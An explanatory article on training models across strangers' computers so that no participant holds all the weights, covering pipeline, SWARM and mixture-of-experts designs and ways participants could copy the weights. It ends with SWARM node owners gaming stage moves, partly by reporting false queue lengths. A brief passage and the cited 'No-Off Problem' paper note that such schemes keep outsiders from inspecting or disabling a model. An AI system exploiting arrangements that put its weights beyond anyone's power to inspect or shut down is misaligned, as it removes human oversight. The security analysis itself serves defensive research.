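# Training AI models across untrusted computers so that no participant holds all the weights

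## What it means to train a model in pieces on strangers' computers

Decentralised training means training a neural network on many computers that belong to different people and exchange data over the internet. Large language models are usually trained in a data centre, where one company owns thousands of identical processors and connects them with very fast links. A decentralised project uses whatever processors its contributors provide, from a home graphics card to a rented cloud machine. Some of these machines are slow, most can disconnect without warning, and their owners may be dishonest.

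The term "decentralised training" also covers runs that a large company spreads over several of its own sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates these from community training over the internet, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) counts Microsoft and Google among the companies building linked data centres that could host them. A community of strangers that wants to sell access to its model afterwards needs to hide the model from the machines' owners, a problem that a company using only its own machines does not have. Some projects hope to do this by cutting the model into pieces.

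Alexander Long founded the company Pluralis Research to build systems of this sort and calls the approach protocol learning. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) defines it as training a model jointly among people who do not trust one another, without any participant or group of participants ever being able to obtain the full set of weights, the numbers that the network learns. Contributors could then charge for use of the model and divide the income, because nobody could set up a cheaper copy elsewhere. The definition still holds if an attacker can extract the weights only by using more computing power than training a new model would take, since the attacker would gain nothing.

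### One training step

A neural network is a long series of calculations. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and training is the search for good values for them. Anyone who has all the weights and knows how to combine them can run the model on their own machines, alter it or pass it on.

A model's weights are arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them with its weights and passes a new list, called activations, to the next layer. A stage is a block of consecutive layers on one machine.

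A toy model might have three stages, each with a single weight and each on a different person's computer. Stage 1 multiplies by 2, stage 2 by 3 and stage 3 by 0.5, so an input of 1 becomes 2, then 6, then an output of 3. If the right answer is 4, the last stage measures the error, here half the square of the difference. The stages then work backwards to compute gradients, which are the rates at which the error would change if a given number rose slightly. Each stage uses the gradient for its output to compute the gradients for its weight and its input, and sends the input's gradient back to the stage before it. It then subtracts a hundredth of its weight's gradient from the weight, which reduces the error.

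| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Activation in | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Activation out | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Gradient coming back | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Gradient for its own weight | −1.5 | −1 | −6 |
| Weight after | 2.015 | 3.01 | 0.56 |

With the new weights, an input of 1 gives about 3.4, which is closer to 4. Language models are trained the same way on text. The input is a passage, the right answer is the next token (a word or fragment of a word), and the step repeats over billions or trillions of tokens.

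During this step, the computers exchanged only activations and gradients, not weights. In the toy example, though, those are enough to reveal a weight. The owners of stages 1 and 3 know that a 2 went into stage 2 and a 6 came out, so they can divide 6 by 2 to get its weight. The weights in real stages are far harder to work out. In the largest model that Pluralis had trained in public by mid-2026, a stage held over a billion weights on average, along with operations that simple division cannot undo. Experiments are needed to find out whether a more sophisticated calculation can undo them.

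### Whole copies or slices

The older way to share the work is data parallelism. Every machine holds a full copy of the model and trains it on a different part of the data, and the machines periodically average their updates. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong et al., 2024) describes a model of 10 billion weights trained on 1 trillion tokens across up to 14 nodes at once, each holding the whole model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes a run with 72 billion weights and about 1.1 trillion tokens, open to anyone who could supply at least eight Nvidia B200 processors and hold a full copy. Both teams published the finished weights, so it didn't matter that participants already had them. A team that wanted to keep its weights secret could not use this method, because every participant ends the run with the complete model.

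Pipeline parallelism splits the model by layers, as in the toy. Each node holds one stage and passes activations forward and gradients back. Its original attraction was that each machine needs less memory. At two bytes per weight, 72 billion weights fill 144 gigabytes before training begins, more than any ordinary graphics card holds. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz puts the cost of a machine that could join Covenant-72B at about $50 an hour, against $1.25 for a processor that could carry one of the sixteen stages of a 100-billion-weight model. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, builds the pipeline system in that comparison, and the system's run lasted about two days on machines the company rented itself. The memory argument still holds, because in data parallelism the model can be no larger than the smallest participating machine can handle.

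Splitting a model across computers increases the traffic between them, because pipeline nodes depend on their neighbours for every batch, whereas data-parallel nodes can work alone for half an hour or more between exchanges. Orion-100B's engineers had to compress each transfer between stages from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2. The system behind Pluralis's public runs, described in *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), also compresses this traffic, by a factor of about 100.

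Engineers first split models across machines to fit them in memory, and only later was the same design used to keep the weights secret. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023), which Agora and Orion-100B both build on, presents a method for training large models on cheap, unreliable machines and includes no defence against copying.

### Nodes that come and go

A pipeline with one machine per stage stops whenever any machine does, and volunteers' machines stop often. Avraham and colleagues report the churn, meaning machines joining and leaving, during the training of a model called Pluralis-8B. There were 669 arrivals and 607 departures in 40 days, or roughly one change every 45 minutes.

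Several nodes hold the same stage so that the others can carry on when one leaves. They work on different batches and occasionally average their weights so that they do not drift apart. Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?* describes this arrangement as a swarm in which each device hosts one stage and several devices replicate it. A new node must download the current weights of its stage before it can help, so every arrival gives a stranger a complete shard (any one node's part of the weights). This matters for secrecy because the replicas and new arrivals that keep a run going also put pieces of the model on more strangers' computers.

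The nodes also need a way to find one another without a central server. Many systems use a distributed hash table, a directory whose entries are stored across the nodes. In Agora, a node that holds a stage announces itself in the directory about every 30 seconds, and its entry expires if it isn't renewed. Programs called trainers, which hold no weights, use the directory to find the nodes serving each stage and route each batch through the pipeline.

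### Who might want a copy

The most ordinary threat is the owner of a curious node, who does all the assigned work correctly but secretly records the weights of one stage, the activations that arrive and the gradients that come back. Other participants see no sign of this. How much the owner can record depends on the design. During Pluralis-8B, activations passed between stages through the trainers, so a trainer handled the inputs and outputs of every stage. For a later run, in September 2026, Pluralis let nodes pass activations directly to each other.

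A coalition is a group of participants who secretly pool their records. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) propose scrambling the stages over time so that pieces from different moments do not fit together. They assume that any coalition controls far fewer nodes than the run has places to fill, which seems fair for a run on the scale of a large company's but is less obvious for a small one. By Cruz's figures, sixteen processors, enough to hold one copy of every stage in Orion-100B, rent for about $20 an hour. Long and colleagues also assume that most participants are honest, and they acknowledge that their protection weakens as fewer of them are.

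A single person or organisation can control many false identities, known as Sybil identities. An attacker can use them to join, copy a stage, leave, and come back under a new name in the hope of getting a different stage. This takes more patience than hardware. Long and colleagues call it a piecewise Sybil attack.

The operator, the organisation that launches the run and hosts its services, does not need to infiltrate the run to get at the weights. For Pluralis-8B, the operator decided which nodes to admit, assigned them to stages and ran the first and last stages itself. Its nodes also saved regular checkpoints (stored copies of the weights), from which new nodes loaded their stage. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights. That can be true of contributors while the operator's own access remains unexplained.

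Last, the paying user of the finished model runs no node, holds no shard, and can only send questions and keep the answers.

### Three routes to a copy

The simplest way to get the full weights is to collect every shard. A coalition can do this at once if its nodes cover all the stages, and a Sybil attacker can do it over weeks. The weights stop changing once training ends, so shards collected in different weeks after that fit together exactly unless the protocol deliberately alters them. Long and colleagues estimate that, for a system without their scrambling, this attack costs essentially nothing compared with training, since the attacker pays only for taking part.

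An attacker who has most of the shards can try to rebuild the missing ones. The direct method, shown in the toy model, is to work out a stage from its inputs and outputs. Long and colleagues describe a slower method, in which the attacker keeps the collected stages fixed and trains replacements for the rest. This takes some fraction of the computing power of a full training run, and the larger that fraction, the stronger the protection. They consider a tenth of the original computing power very likely to be out of reach for an individual or a coalition. Long's definition from two years earlier required more computing power than the original training run.

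The remaining route is to imitate the finished model without using its shards. The attacker collects many of the model's answers and trains another model to give similar ones, a technique called distillation. The result is a different set of weights that behaves much like the original. Long and colleagues set this threat aside because their work concerns attackers who take part in training. Splitting a model into pieces does not prevent distillation, because users of a sharded model receive the same kind of answers as users of a model kept in one building.

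### Private data and honest work

These systems face two other problems, and people can easily mistake a solution to either one for a way to keep the weights secret.

Splitting a model so that no participant holds all the weights does not necessarily keep the training data private. In *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training*, Dai, Lu and Zhou (2025) split a published model into six stages for fine-tuning on private text, and assumed that the owner of the third stage would try to recover that text. The attacker ran public text through the early layers of the published version, recorded the activations, and trained a second model to turn activations back into words. Applied to the activations the attacker received during fine-tuning, the second model recovered 62% of the private email addresses exactly in a run with GPT2-XL. The attack relied on the published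 weights, which a run from scratch does not start from. Some runs also have no private text to protect. Pluralis-8B, for example, was trained on FineWeb-Edu, an openly available collection of web pages, and only its weights were supposed to stay out of reach. Federated learning is the reverse case, in which participants such as hospitals keep their records at home while each trains a copy of a shared model. Long (2025), in *A Third Path*, recalls researchers repeatedly mistaking one idea for the other.

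The other problem is checking that nodes do honest work. A contributor rewarded for computing has a reason to send made-up numbers and save the electricity, and a saboteur may send bad ones on purpose. In a pipeline the errors spread because later stages build on the false activations. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) put trusted verifier nodes between the stages to compare each worker's numbers with a running average and ban workers that stray too far. They used this method to train models of up to 4 billion weights with as many as 176 workers. A curious node would still pass these checks because its numbers are correct. The verifiers also have to read all the traffic between stages, which could be used to rebuild a stage, so the secrecy of the weights depends on them too.

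### Kinds of evidence

The evidence about copying comes from several kinds of work. Engineers have tested sharded systems in the laboratory, mostly for speed and for how well they survive machine failures. The case for wanting secrecy is economic and rests on reasoning about who would pay for what. Probability calculations give the odds that a coalition gathers every stage, but they are only as accurate as their assumption about how many nodes the attackers control. Cryptography provides exact definitions of a secret share, which can be compared with a layer of a network. In attack experiments, researchers try to rebuild layers or imitate whole models, but a failed attack may only mean that nobody has yet tried a better one. Simulations test the proposed defences. Long and colleagues ran theirs on single machines, and used models of around a billion weights or fewer to test the scrambling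 of finished models. The consequences for safety are still debated, although Long and colleagues concede that their method would prevent outsiders from inspecting or disabling a model's weights. Public training runs provide records of strangers training on their own machines, but those records would not show whether a participant had secretly saved a stage to disk.

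## Laboratory tests of hosting a model's experts on separate peers

Pipelines survive the loss of a machine by keeping several copies of each stage. An earlier idea was to divide each layer into many alternative parts, so that no single part is essential. Ryabinin and Gusev (2020) proposed this for volunteers' home computers in *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts*, and called the project Learning@home. They planned for a thousand to a million machines and expected 5 to 20% of them to fail at least once on an ordinary day.

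Ryabinin and Gusev's design builds on the mixture of experts, a type of network that dates from 1991. An ordinary layer applies all its weights to every input. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many smaller networks, the experts, and a gating network that scores them for each input. The layer sends the input only to the few experts with the highest scores and averages their outputs, giving more weight to the higher-scoring ones. Many current language models work this way. In a data centre the experts run on processors with fast links between them, but Ryabinin and Gusev put them on separate computers, or peers, that communicate over the internet.

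### Finding and calling an expert

Ryabinin and Gusev gave each expert a position on a grid because a gating network cannot score a million experts one by one for every input. On a two-dimensional grid, the gating network computes one score for each row and one for each column. An expert's score for an input x is the sum of its row and column scores, g₀(x)[row] + g₁(x)[column], where g₀ and g₁ are small linear layers. With 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, 2,048 numbers are enough to rank about a million experts.

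The peers also need to know which experts are online, so they keep a distributed hash table, the kind of shared directory that Agora uses. The table lists the occupied columns in each row and the address of the machine that hosts each expert.

Ryabinin and Gusev's appendix has an example grid with six experts, at positions (1,3), (2,1), (2,2), (2,6), (3,2) and (3,5). Suppose each input goes to two experts, and for one input the gating network gives rows 1, 2 and 3 scores of 0.5, 2 and 1 (invented for this illustration). The search keeps the two highest-scoring rows, 2 and 3, finds their occupied columns in the directory and adds each column's score to its row's score.

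| Expert | Row score | Column score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,1) | 2 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| (2,2) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| (2,6) | 2 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| (3,2) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (3,5) | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

The search selects experts (2,2) and (2,1). It is quick but imperfect, since it would have missed (1,3) however high column 3 scored. The trainer, the program that prepares the batch, sends the activations to both hosts and averages the outputs they return. It weights each expert in proportion to the exponential of its score, which gives 69% to (2,2) and 31% to (2,1).

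During the backward pass, the trainer sends each expert its input again, along with the gradient for its output. The host repeats the calculation, returns the gradient for the input and immediately updates the expert's weights. Trainers do not wait for one another, and each can have hundreds of batches in progress. By the time a gradient arrives, another trainer may have changed the weights used to compute it, which makes the gradient stale. Staleness builds up more slowly than in an ordinary network because two inputs usually go to different experts.

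If the host of (2,1) goes offline, the trainer leaves that expert out, gives (2,2) the full mixing weight, and continues training. Each host also regularly saves its experts' latest weights in the directory, so another volunteer can download them and take over.

### The experiments of 2020

Ryabinin and Gusev tested Learning@home on a few machines of their own and on rented ones, without volunteers. To measure speed, they spread 224 identical blocks over four consumer graphics cards and added a random delay after each block to imitate the internet. In the larger of two versions, the blocks held about 5.6 billion weights in total. Learning@home kept nearly the same speed as delays approached 200 milliseconds, while an ordinary split of the model across machines slowed down sharply. Learning@home was also much faster on three cloud machines in the western United States, the eastern United States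 and western Europe. With simple feed-forward blocks, it processed 300.8 examples a second against 7.23 for the ordinary split. With Transformer blocks, the kind that language models use, it processed 0.68 against 0.01.

Searching the directory for the best four experts took 317 milliseconds with 100 directory nodes and 764 milliseconds with 10,000. That's a modest increase for a network a hundred times larger, though a model needs a search at every layer.

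The other tests checked whether a model still learns when gradients are stale and experts fail to respond. On handwritten digits, Ryabinin and Gusev compared an ordinary four-layer network with mixtures of experts that did the same amount of computation per input. They tried 16 workers with an average delay of 100 milliseconds, then 64 workers with a delay of one second, and made each expert drop a tenth of its requests. Long delays slowed learning in every model, but much less in the mixtures, and least in the largest one.

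Ryabinin and Gusev then trained a small language model on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. The model had 16 layers of 16 experts, with four experts working on each input, and was trained with one-second delays and the same 10% failure rate. It did better with the failures than without them. They attribute this to randomly missing experts keeping the model from memorising the small dataset, a benefit that might disappear with the trillion tokens of a modern run.

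NeurIPS accepted the paper and published the reviews. The reviewers liked the idea more than the evidence, and one refused to raise the score because it is "hard to know how a P2P system will perform until it is deployed".

### Experts over slow links since 2020

Learning@home's software library, Hivemind, moved towards other methods. Its *Quick Start* shows newcomers how to train by averaging weights between peers that each hold the whole network. Researchers returned to spreading experts across peers in 2025 and 2026, with larger models but still under laboratory conditions.

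*PC-MoE* (Zhang, Ding and Low, 2025) stayed closest to the 2020 design. Eight parties fine-tuned a language model together. Each kept its own copy of everything except the experts, hosted an eighth of the experts and called the others remotely. Average accuracy over seven tests was 40.3%, compared with 40.9% for a model trained in one place on everybody's data and 38.6% for parties working alone. Each party needed about a third of the usual memory.

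Remote calls are slow because activations cross the internet at every layer. *FoMoE* (Sani, Cao and colleagues, 2026) avoids them. Each site stores some of the experts and trains with those alone, skipping any others the gating network would have chosen, and the sites combine their weights only occasionally. This reduced traffic by a factor of up to 1.42 compared with the best methods that exchange whole models. The tests used identical workers with steady connections, and the figures for models of around 100 billion weights come from calculations, not training runs.

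In *Heterogeneous Decentralized Diffusion Models* (2026), each expert is an image-generating model that trains on its own share of the data without any communication, and a router combines them only when someone uses the system.

### How an outsider could copy the experts

Ryabinin and Gusev considered attackers, mainly saboteurs who flood the network, pose as many peers or return wrong numbers. They did not try to hide the weights, and their design makes them easy to copy.

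Every worker has the gating network, because trainers need it to choose experts. Trainers also hold the part of the model that converts each batch into the first layer's input. The experts are therefore the only parts that a participant might lack.

Any participant can look up the host of any expert in the directory and query it, and Ryabinin and Gusev describe no check on who sends a request. A node in a pipeline sees only the activations that reach it, whereas a Learning@home peer can choose its own inputs and request as many outputs as the host will compute. This would help an attacker reconstruct an expert from its inputs and outputs. An attacker could also damage an expert by sending false gradients, which the host would use to update the weights.

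A single peer could copy all the experts without a coalition or false identities, because the hosts save their weights in the directory. Ryabinin and Gusev's appendix describes the directory as a dictionary "that can be accessed by every participant", so the peer could download the experts one after another, given enough time. Encrypting the saved weights would not prevent this, because a replacement host has to read them, and in an open project the replacement is a stranger. Long and colleagues list Hivemind among the systems with no mechanism to prevent extraction.

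Ryabinin and Gusev also imagined that participants might earn use of a model according to how much they contributed. Their design could not enforce this, because a peer that contributed nothing could take the weights and run the model independently.

Some later designs expose just as much. In *When MoE Meets Blockchain* (2025), the computers that do the work download the experts they need from a storage layer, and the blockchain checks their results without hiding the weights. In FoMoE, every site holds all the attention weights, the embeddings (which turn tokens into numbers) and any experts that the sites share. One setting also periodically reshuffles the remaining experts among the sites, so a site that stayed long enough could save one set after another. PC-MoE improves on this by keeping each expert on its owner's machine, but the other parties can still send the expert inputs and record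 its outputs.

### What half of the experts are worth

A coalition of attackers may not need every expert, since a modest share of them might be enough for a good model. Research on pruning (deleting experts to save memory) gives some idea of how many the coalition would need.

*Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of deleting the same number of experts from every layer of several published models. One deletes experts at random, and the other keeps the experts that together best reproduce each layer's original output. The table shows the percentage of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500 solved by models with 128 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer.

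| Model | All experts | Random half | Well-chosen half | Well-chosen quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 96.4 | 0.0 | 95.5 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 97.6 | 0.6 | 96.1 | 91.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 97.9 | 27.1 | 96.2 | 80.5 |

The value of a partial set therefore depends heavily on whether the attacker can choose which experts it gets. If an operator assigns experts to nodes at random, a coalition holding half the experts may have an almost useless model. In Learning@home, the attacker can download any expert and could pick the best half. Choosing well requires activations from the full model, but an ordinary trainer sees those whenever it runs a batch. Even the crude method of keeping the half that the model uses most often gave scores of 66%, 93% and 75% on the three models.

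Markovic-Voronov and colleagues raised the scores for a well-chosen quarter of the experts to between 87% and 95% by retraining the remaining weights. They doubt that this would repair a model that pruning had badly damaged, but they did not try it on the random halves.

Some of the damage from random deletion probably comes from losing a few unusually important experts. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found three among the 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Deleting those three cut the model's score on school mathematics problems from 90% to 42%, while deleting three at random made no difference. The three are in different layers, so a random half of each layer includes all of them only one time in eight. A defender might try to keep such experts on trusted machines, but an attacker could look for them too, because the same experts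 produce extremely large output values whatever text the model reads.

The experts behind the table's results were selected for mathematics, and a different set would be best for writing code. Keeping half of the experts for coding lowered the three models' scores by 4 to 13 percentage points. However, a partial set does not have to be this specialised. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) reports that about half of the experts in GPT-OSS, a model with public weights, can be removed without lowering its scores, and that the pattern is similar across subjects.

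Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, report worse results from pruning standard models. Their standard mixture lost about 10 percentage points on knowledge tests when they kept a quarter of its experts, and about 15 when they kept an eighth. Their much smaller model, with 14 billion weights, and simpler ways of choosing experts may explain much of the difference. They also trained a second model in which all the words of a document had to share a limited pool of experts. It lost only about 1 point with a quarter of its experts and 3 points with an eighth.

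Their result matters for secrecy because a training method can make a partial set of experts more valuable. Learning@home pushes in this direction, since Ryabinin and Gusev expected that regularly missing experts would lead the others to learn overlapping skills. FoMoE goes further. Each site trains without calling the others, so it already has a language model that runs on the experts it holds. Making a mixture of experts able to survive the loss of a peer therefore conflicts with making a stolen part of it useless.

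Pipelines have a milder form of the same conflict, because spare copies put a stage's weights on more computers but don't make the model work without that stage. If an attacker lacks one stage, every input is affected, whereas if an attacker lacks some experts, many inputs can avoid them. A model with a missing stage may still work, because most language models add a layer's output to its input. This lets an attacker skip a missing layer, and some compression methods delete whole layers. Skipping the first or last stage is harder, because the model needs them to read and produce text.

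The attack experiments published with these later systems concern threats other than copying an expert. Those in *When MoE Meets Blockchain* involve manipulated data, and those in PC-MoE try to recover the training text. From the gradients that one party could see, Zhang and colleagues recovered a few scattered words and no correct pairs of neighbouring words. Ryabinin and Gusev's tests could not have detected copying, because a peer that secretly downloaded every expert would not have changed the speeds or learning curves.

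## Laboratory tests of SWARM: random routes through replaceable nodes

Learning@home worked only with mixtures of experts and needed links of at least 1 gigabit a second. Ryabinin and colleagues noted both limits in 2023 when they presented SWARM parallelism, which splits an ordinary model by layers into stages and assigns several nodes to each. They designed it for volunteers' computers and for preemptible cloud machines, which providers rent out for a tenth to a half of the normal price and can take back without notice.

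### Picking a route for each batch

An ordinary pipeline is a fixed chain of machines and runs at the speed of the slowest one. In SWARM, a trainer builds a new route for every small batch by picking one node from each stage, sending more batches to faster nodes.

For each node in a stage, the trainer keeps an estimate of how long the node takes to process a batch, based on its recent response times, and a running total of the time assigned to it. The trainer sends each batch to the node with the lowest total, then adds that node's estimated time to its total. Suppose node A takes 1 second per batch and node B takes 2, both totals start at zero, and ties go to A. The first six batches go to A, B, A, A, B and A, so A processes four and B two, in proportion to their speeds.

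Response times include network delay, so trainers send more work to nearby nodes. Ryabinin and colleagues call the method stochastic wiring, although the rule is deterministic. Routes vary because many trainers apply the rule independently to estimates that keep changing.

Each node keeps a queue of batches to work through while new ones arrive, which keeps much of the network delay from slowing it down. With identical, reliable cards and no added delay, SWARM was slightly slower than GPipe, a standard pipeline method. With added delays of about 100 milliseconds, GPipe took 109 minutes to process a large batch through layers 4,096 numbers wide, and SWARM took 48.

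Once the nodes of a stage have collectively processed enough examples, they average their gradients and all apply the same update to their weights, so the replicas stay identical.

### Replacing and moving nodes

If a node does not respond, the trainer sends the batch to another node in the same stage and ignores the first until it next announces itself in the directory, which nodes do every few minutes. If a node leaves before sharing all its gradients, the others process extra examples to replace the missing ones. A new node copies the weights and the optimizer's statistics (running averages of past gradients that the update rule needs) from a node already in its stage. Training continues as long as every stage has at least one working node and at least one trainer is running.

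When nodes leave, one stage can run short while another has plenty, so SWARM moves nodes between stages. In the main experiment, every node wrote the length of its queue in the directory every 300 seconds. Suppose the queues in stage 1 hold 1, 2 and 3 batches, those in stage 2 hold 8 and 9, and those in stage 3 hold 3, 4 and 4. The totals are 6, 17 and 11, so the node with the shortest queue in stage 1, the least busy stage, moves to stage 2, the busiest. It downloads that stage's weights and optimizer statistics, then starts work. Only one node moves at a time.

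Ryabinin and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on 32 hours of real arrivals and departures among their cloud machines. The table shows the pipeline's speed as a percentage of the best that any arrangement of the available nodes could have achieved.

| | Whole period | First hour | Last hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moves | 83 | 99 | 45 |
| A move every 300 seconds | 96 | 99 | 89 |
| A move every 60 seconds | 98 | 100 | 92 |

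Pipelines with more stages, up to 32, lost more speed whether or not nodes moved between stages, because each stage was more likely to run short of nodes at some point.

### The square-cube law

Bandwidth was the other obstacle, but Ryabinin and colleagues observed that it becomes less of a problem as layers get wider. They called this the square-cube law, after the rule in physics that an object's volume grows faster than its surface area.

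A layer of width d represents each token as d numbers. Its main work is to multiply those numbers by square tables of weights with d rows and d columns, which takes d² multiplications per table. It then sends d numbers to the next layer. At width 4, one table takes 16 multiplications for 4 numbers sent, or 4 per number. At width 8, it takes 64 multiplications for 8 numbers sent, or 8 per number. Doubling the width therefore quadruples the computation but only doubles the traffic. (The words "square" and "cube" come from processing n tokens at width n, which takes n³ multiplications and sends n² numbers.)

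Ryabinin and colleagues checked this with twelve Transformer layers on twelve servers, each with one Nvidia V100 graphics card and a 500-megabit link. They processed 512 tokens at a time. The traffic figures in the table assume two bytes per number and cover only the forward direction.

| Layer width | Operations per layer | Data sent forward | Operations per number sent | Share of time the card was busy |
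|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 22 billion | 0.8 MB | 56,000 | 18% |
| 4,096 | 620 billion | 4.2 MB | 296,000 | 32% |
| 12,288 | 5.5 trillion | 12.6 MB | 874,000 | 82% |

The widest layer, the size used in GPT-3, is 16 times as wide as the narrowest. It needs 250 times the computation but sends only 16 times the data. Network delay reduces the benefit of wider layers but doesn't eliminate it. With a round trip of 100 milliseconds, about the delay between continents, the share of time that processors were busy fell to 60% for the widest layers and 3% for the narrowest.

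The law concerns the width of the layers, not the total number of weights. Adding more layers of the same width, each on its own machine, leaves the ratio of computation to traffic unchanged. Putting several layers on each machine improves the ratio, because only the last one sends its output over the internet. Ryabinin and colleagues estimate that three of the widest layers per machine would keep the GPUs busy more than 90% of the time. But this also splits the model into fewer pieces, which makes it easier for an attacker to collect them all and copy the model.

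### The experiments of 2023

In the main experiment, Ryabinin and colleagues trained a language model on 400 preemptible machines, each with one T4, a low-power Nvidia card. The model had 1.01 billion weights in three stages. Each stage ran one Transformer block 16 times in a row instead of holding 16 different blocks, which reduced the number of gradients the replicas had to average. The model therefore needed as much computation as an ordinary model with 13 billion weights. The nodes also rounded activations and gradients to 8 bits, half the usual size.

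The researchers trained the same model by data parallelism on 128 A100 cards, which are much faster than T4s. After about four weeks, the two learning curves were similar. The T4 machines processed 17.6 examples a second, or 92% of the limit they would have reached with an infinitely fast network. When each stage held 16 different blocks, their speed fell to 8.8 examples a second, or 46% of that limit.

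Ryabinin and colleagues report a network speed of under 200 megabits a second. But in their load tests, a T4 node in the middle stage sent 318 megabits a second and received 398 on average, and they add roughly 100 more for averaging, downloads and other overheads. A 200-megabit connection would therefore leave even this modest card idle part of the time.

Training ALBERT, a small language model, to a fixed level of quality cost $1,374 and took 175 hours on eight reliable V100 cards. With SWARM on 32 preemptible T4s, it cost $498 and took 141 hours.

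These results are now mainly of historical interest, because Orion-100B had about a hundred times as many weights and newer systems send far less data between stages. *Nesterov Method for Asynchronous Pipeline Parallel Optimization* (2025) tested a version of SWARM in which each node updates its weights after every small batch without waiting for the others. Training became unstable because the gradients were stale. A second version, which corrects for the delay by extrapolating each weight's latest change, learned better than both the first version and the original SWARM.

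### Compressing the traffic between stages

Rounding to 8 bits only halves the traffic, so Ryabinin and colleagues also tried stronger compression. In the most severe test, a narrow extra layer reduced the number of values passed between four stages to a quarter. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 19.7 to 28.9, whereas with 8-bit rounding it stayed at 19.7. Compression errors spread through the later stages, as a dishonest node's false activations do.

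*Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) avoids the errors by restricting what the layers can produce. Each layer of a Transformer adds its output to a running total that begins with the token's embedding. The method constrains some of the weights in each layer so that everything the layers add is a combination of the same 40 directions, out of a possible 4,096. For example, if a model of width 4 allowed only the direction in which all four numbers are equal, its layers could add (3, 3, 3, 3) but not (4, 2, 3, 3). A sender could then transmit a single 3, and the receiver could restore the other numbers exactly. With 40 directions, a stage sends 40 numbers per token, about a hundredth of the usual amount. The embeddings do not fit into the 40 directions, so every node stores a fixed table of them and looks up each token.

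Ramasinghe and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion weights for 12 hours on simulated 80-megabit links. It processed 592 tokens a second with compression and 36 without. An uncompressed model on 100-gigabit links processed 603 and reached about the same perplexity. They also trained a model with 8 billion weights on cards spread across North America, Europe and Asia. With compression it trained about as fast as a run in a single region, and without compression it was 13 times slower.

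*ResBM* (Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues, 2026) places a small trainable network at each boundary instead. The half on the sending node reduces 4,096 numbers per token to 32, and the half on the receiving node expands them again. For a model with 2 billion weights, this cut the traffic per training step from about 117 megabytes to 0.9, a factor of 128. After 26 billion tokens, perplexity was 21.77, against 21.75 without compression. The comparison favours the compressed model because it used Muon, a newer optimizer, while the uncompressed one used the standard AdamW. Aboudib and colleagues found that Muon speeds up learning in uncompressed models too. They work at Macrocosmos, and Cruz reports that Orion-100B used the method with 64-fold compression.

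Researchers disagree about whether such strong compression harms the model. Long and colleagues describe Subspace Networks as lossless and call decentralised pipeline training "now well established". Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026), in *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism*, trained models on equal numbers of tokens and found that Subspace Networks raised the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, by 8 to 15% at only four- to eightfold compression. For a model with 1 billion weights, the average score on four standard tests fell from 44.1 to 37.6. Their own method, in which each boundary learns its own set of directions, kept the loss within about 2% of the uncompressed model's at the same compression. At 16-fold compression, the loss was still only 2 to 3% higher than the uncompressed model's, but the average test score dropped to about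 32, so the loss alone can fail to reveal serious damage.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from different baselines. Janson et al. compared everything with an uncompressed model trained with Muon, whereas Ramasinghe et al. used AdamW. Aboudib et al. found that Muon spreads a model's information over more directions, which leaves less to discard. The largest test so far is Pluralis-8B, which used Subspace Networks. Avraham et al. report that it ended within a small margin of a reference run in a data centre.

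Averaging the replicas' weights also uses bandwidth. *AsyncMesh* (Ajanthan, Ramasinghe and colleagues, 2026) averages a random 5% of the weights at a time and continues training while the data travels. The averages arrive late, so each node adds an estimate of how far the weights have moved in the meantime. A model with 1 billion weights reached a perplexity of 19.53, compared with 19.62 for ordinary averaging, which makes every node wait.

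Ajanthan and colleagues calculate that a 100-megabit-per-second connection would be enough for a stage of 1.5 billion weights. Sending 5 per cent of them means sending 75 million weights, each with four bytes for its value and four for its position. That is 600 megabytes, which takes 48 seconds. The method tolerated a delay of 50 training steps, or 50 seconds if each step takes one second. The experiments ran on data-centre machines, so this is only an estimate for home connections.

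### How SWARM hands out the model

Ryabinin and colleagues ran their experiments on machines they controlled. They planned for nodes that crash or disconnect, not for owners who want to keep a copy of the model. With 400 machines split across three stages, roughly 130 held each third of the model at any time.

Moves between stages spread the weights further, because a node that moves from stage 1 to stage 2 downloads the weights of stage 2, and its owner can keep those of stage 1. In the main experiment, two moves to the right stages would have been enough for a node to collect the whole model. One move every 300 seconds is up to 288 moves a day across the run. The odds that one node passes through every stage by chance depend on the numbers of nodes, stages and moves, but an attacker would not have to rely on chance.

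In the published algorithm, each node reads the queue lengths in the directory and decides for itself whether to move to another stage. An attacker could change the software to move at will. They could also keep the software unchanged and report an empty queue, which would make their node the first to leave whenever its stage was the least busy. An accomplice in another stage could report a very long queue to draw the node there. New nodes choose their stage by the same rule.

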